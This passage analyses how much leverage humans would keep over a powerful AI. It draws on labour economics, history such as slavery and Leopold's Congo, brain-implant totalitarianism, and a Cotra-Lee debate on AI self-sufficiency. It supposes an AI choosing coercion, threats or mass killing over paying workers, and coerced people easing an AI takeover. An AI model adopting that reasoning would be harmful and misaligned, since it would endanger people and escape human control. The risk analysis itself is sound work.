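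Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the same comparison with resource-rich states. They expect big companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, and only later to dismiss people, beginning with the most junior. In their example, an AI system released in 2030 does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. This order weakens workers' leverage, because people a company never hired cannot go on strike. Drago and Laine also expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, so an electrician might keep her leverage for longer than an analyst.

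The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway was a stable democracy before it found its oil, and it still is one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Rights can evidently outlast the need that helped to produce them, at least where strong institutions already exist. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people still staff Norway's courts and army, and that pensioners have working children who vote. Past cases cannot settle the question, because no government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its citizens.

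*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A workforce with leverage could interrupt it. If the technicians who run chip factories refused to work, they would slow the development of the systems meant to replace them. But they would have to strike while those systems still depended on them, which might be before most of the technicians had been harmed.

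### The cheapest way to get the work done

Suppose an AI runs a factory that depends on 100 technicians, and it loses $1 million for every day they refuse to work. If it had no alternative, they could together demand almost $1 million a day, or almost $10,000 each. But if it could fly in replacements for $50,000 a day, or spend $20,000 a day on guards and threats to keep the technicians working, it would have no selfish reason to pay them more than $20,000 a day in total, or $200 each. The price of a substitute also caps pay in ordinary labour markets, and coercion can lower the cap further.

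Resistance makes force more expensive. If technicians who work under guard have a 1 per cent chance each day of causing a $5 million breakdown, by sabotage or by keeping quiet about a fault, force costs another $50,000 a day on average. Replacing the technicians is then cheaper than force, and they can ask for up to $500 each.

People whose work requires judgement have some protection against force, because their work is hard to check. A guard can weigh a sack of cotton, but he can't easily tell whether an engineer has inspected a valve properly. The protection is weaker if the AI understands the work well enough to check it.

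Ricardo's argument shows only that both sides can gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone. The stronger side may still rob the weaker one if it would gain more that way than by trading.

### Ants, bees and horses

The fact that humans don't trade with ants, which skeptics often cite, is a weaker reason than it sounds to doubt that a powerful AI would bargain with humans. Ants could do plenty of useful work. A million ants eat roughly 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and for a little more than that they might keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs. They could also clean the insides of pipes, which people find much harder. The main obstacle to trade is that nobody can tell ants what to do or promise to pay them for it, whereas an AI could easily do both with people.

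But communication isn't enough for trade, because the ants would also have to remember the agreement and keep to it. An AI might consider people too unreliable to deal with, especially if a few of them responded to its offers with sabotage. Any trade would also last only until the AI had a cheaper way to do the work. And an AI could use language to threaten people instead of trading with them, as slave owners did with the people they owned.

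Bees are a better comparison, because people do need them. Beekeepers want honey and pollination, so they house their bees and treat them for disease. They also subdue them with smoke, replace their honey with cheap syrup and kill queens whose colonies are too aggressive. Being useful has helped honeybees survive, but beekeepers largely decide how the bees live and which ones breed. An AI that could alter people might similarly prefer to make them more obedient.

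The protection can end quickly, as it did for horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work. Owners fed and stabled their animals while they needed them, because a starved horse can't pull a plough. Once owners had tractors, they bred far fewer animals.

But horses never owned land, voted or had any say in whether a farmer bought a tractor. People can use the years in which others need them to acquire property and legal rights. That would help them later only if somebody still had the power and the will to enforce those rights.

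### Cotton, rubber and furs

Slavery shows that greater need can lead to more coercion. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, invented in 1793, mechanised seed removal and made cotton far more profitable, but the crop still had to be picked by hand. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Automating seed removal had made the people who picked cotton more valuable, and their owners took the gain. The owners also had more to lose from abolition, and they eventually fought a war to prevent it.

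Enslaved people did have some leverage. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where they made up about nine-tenths of the population, they revolted in 1791 and had founded independent Haiti by 1804. Their numbers and the wars between European powers helped them. Their overseers were also few and had to sleep. An AI with enough cameras could watch everyone all the time, although it would still need some way to punish people who ignored it.

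King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908 and made a fortune from its wild rubber, which he depended on local people to gather. His agents took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough, and his soldiers killed villagers who fell short. Historians think millions may have died from violence, hunger and disease. Leopold needed workers, but no particular one, and killing some of them frightened the rest. An AI that needed people might likewise be able to kill a great many of them and still have enough left.

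Other colonial governments in Africa obtained workers by making it hard to live without wages. Farmers with enough land had little reason to work in a mine or on a settler's estate, so officials seized land and demanded taxes in cash. The farmers could then refuse a bad job only by breaking the law or going hungry. This is one reason to expect people with land or savings to be better able to refuse an AI's terms than people who own nothing.

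European colonists in North America both traded with Native peoples and robbed them. They generally paid for furs, because the easiest way to get them was from hunters who knew the country and would come back the next year. Massachusetts accepted wampum, Native shell beads, as legal money for a time. Colonists and their governments bought some land but took huge areas by force or fraud, because the land was just as useful to them without its owners. An AI would have a similar reason to pay people if it wanted their skills, but not if it wanted the land under their city, which it could take without their help.

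Scarcity of labour alone doesn't determine how well workers do. After plague killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, landlords across much of the continent were short of workers. In England, peasants moved to whoever paid best, despite laws against it, and wages rose. In much of eastern Europe, landlords gradually obtained laws that tied peasants to their estates. Historians still argue about why the regions differed, but workers did better where landlords could not stop them leaving.

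### Taking away the ability to refuse

All of these rulers had to deal with people who could at least plan to disobey. *A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020) argues that brain-computer interfaces could remove this difficulty and make a totalitarian state permanent. Devices that read the brain would expose disloyal people before they acted. Devices that write to the brain could punish a disloyal thought or suppress the anger behind it. Rafferty adds that nuclear weapons already protect such a state from invasion. If democracies occasionally become dictatorships, and dictatorships with implants never change back, the number of permanent dictatorships can only grow.

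He estimates the chance of a permanent worldwide regime of this kind within a century by multiplying five probabilities:

| Condition | Rafferty's low estimate |
|---|---|
| Companies or governments develop suitable devices | 70% |
| Some government uses them to control its people | 30% |
| This kind of rule spreads worldwide | 5% |
| It reaches nearly everyone | 90% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% |
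| All five | about 0.85% |

Rafferty has only moderate confidence that his estimates are right to within a factor of ten. The total depends heavily on the guess about the chance of worldwide spread. If that chance is 0.5 per cent instead of 5, the total drops below one in a thousand.

A state would need far better technology than today's implants, which mostly decode attempted movement and speech. Its devices would have to detect disloyalty in millions of people, each of whose brains represents ideas differently, and then reliably change their attitudes.

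It would also need an enormous amount of surgery. Rafferty sets the threshold for large-scale control at about a fifth of the population, which is 10 million people in a country of 50 million. A thousand surgical teams, each doing five operations a day, 250 days a year, would take eight years, which would give people plenty of time to notice and resist. A cap that worked through the skull would avoid the surgery, but its wearer could take it off.

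The state would also have to keep the people who ran the system loyal. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 when his army turned against him during mass protests. Officers without implants could still plot a coup, and if they had implants, whoever maintained the software could use it against the dictator. The dictator would eventually die, leaving control of everyone's loyalty to a successor who might have different plans.

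A ruler who wanted to stop relying on soldiers' loyalty might find it easier to replace them with robots, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, than to give them implants. Implants would be more useful to a ruler who still needed human workers, because they could stop those workers from refusing. Implants might also restrain rulers if rivals could use them to check whether a ruler intended to break a treaty. This would work only if the ruler couldn't fake the reading, and a government that built the device might well be able to.

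### When AI could manage alone

How long people keep their leverage depends on when AI no longer needs them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes testing for this by asking whether a population of AI systems could survive and keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that did this work.

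*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within 10 years. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee bases his caution partly on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. They need hands that can grip an object without crushing it, and they must be cheap to repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human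 body can work for decades.

He also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Experienced workers know which settings keep a particular machine running, and much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook.

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. She expects companies to train AI on the skills of chip workers because more chip production would be very profitable, and she thinks a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also considers a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that something like this might work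 but thinks it could take decades to develop.

Cotra and Lee may disagree more about which robots are good enough to count than about how fast factories can grow. Suppose companies made 10,000 adequate humanoids this year and doubled production every year. They would have made about 10 million after 10 years, 160 million after 14 and more than a billion after 17. That fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but Lee doesn't think those machines are close to what AI would need. The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If each lasted a week, a company making 10 million a year would have fewer than 200,000 working at any time.

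### Cameras and earpieces

People could lose most of their leverage before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra describes a possible earlier stage in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces while an AI directs them, much as software directs some warehouse workers now. Lee thinks that, "if you had willing human bodies", an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would not put up with it.

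The earpiece would weaken each worker's position. An AI that needs an engineer with 20 years' experience has to keep that engineer cooperative. If it can talk anyone through the repair, it no longer needs the engineer's skill and can choose from billions of people. It could depend completely on human labour and still be able to replace any particular worker within hours.

Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, though he is unsure of the exact number. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work in a Chilean mine, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1 per cent, and somebody else would have to climb telephone poles in another country. The number makes an enormous difference to how an AI could obtain their cooperation:

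| | 3,000 people | 30 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of paying each of them $1 million a year | $3 billion | $30 trillion, about a quarter of world output |
| Chance that nobody rebels or raises the alarm, if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so | 5% | Practically zero |
| Time to replace them one for one with a million new robots a year | About a day | 30 years |

The second row assumes that people decide independently, but a frightened group may stay silent together, and one successful rebel may inspire many others. Still, an AI could put 3,000 people in a few guarded compounds, but not 30 million scattered across every continent. Cotra worries that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make an AI takeover much easier. Lee adds that if only a thousand bodies were necessary, the AI could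 use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

A large workforce is harder to control, but it also has more trouble organising itself. If 30 million workers went on strike, an AI might keep its most important power stations and chip factories going by offering better terms to the few who worked there. The strikers' numbers would protect them only if enough of those few joined the strike.

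Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She wants researchers to map the work behind chips and electricity, count how many people it still requires, and track how that number changes. If robots take over little more of this work in the next few years, or if general-purpose robotics stagnates, she will expect AI to become self-sufficient later than she does now. She would also watch how much robotic hands improve and how many humanoid robots companies make.

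Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids improved faster than he predicts in price and ease of repair, or if their numbers rose rapidly. Even clumsy hands might be good enough, since engineers could fit machines with bigger knobs. Rapid progress in specialised robots but not in humanoids would support his view that people will remain essential, because people would still have to carry parts to robots bolted to the factory floor. Cotra would count specialised robots as progress towards self-sufficiency if they reduced the number of people the whole system needed.
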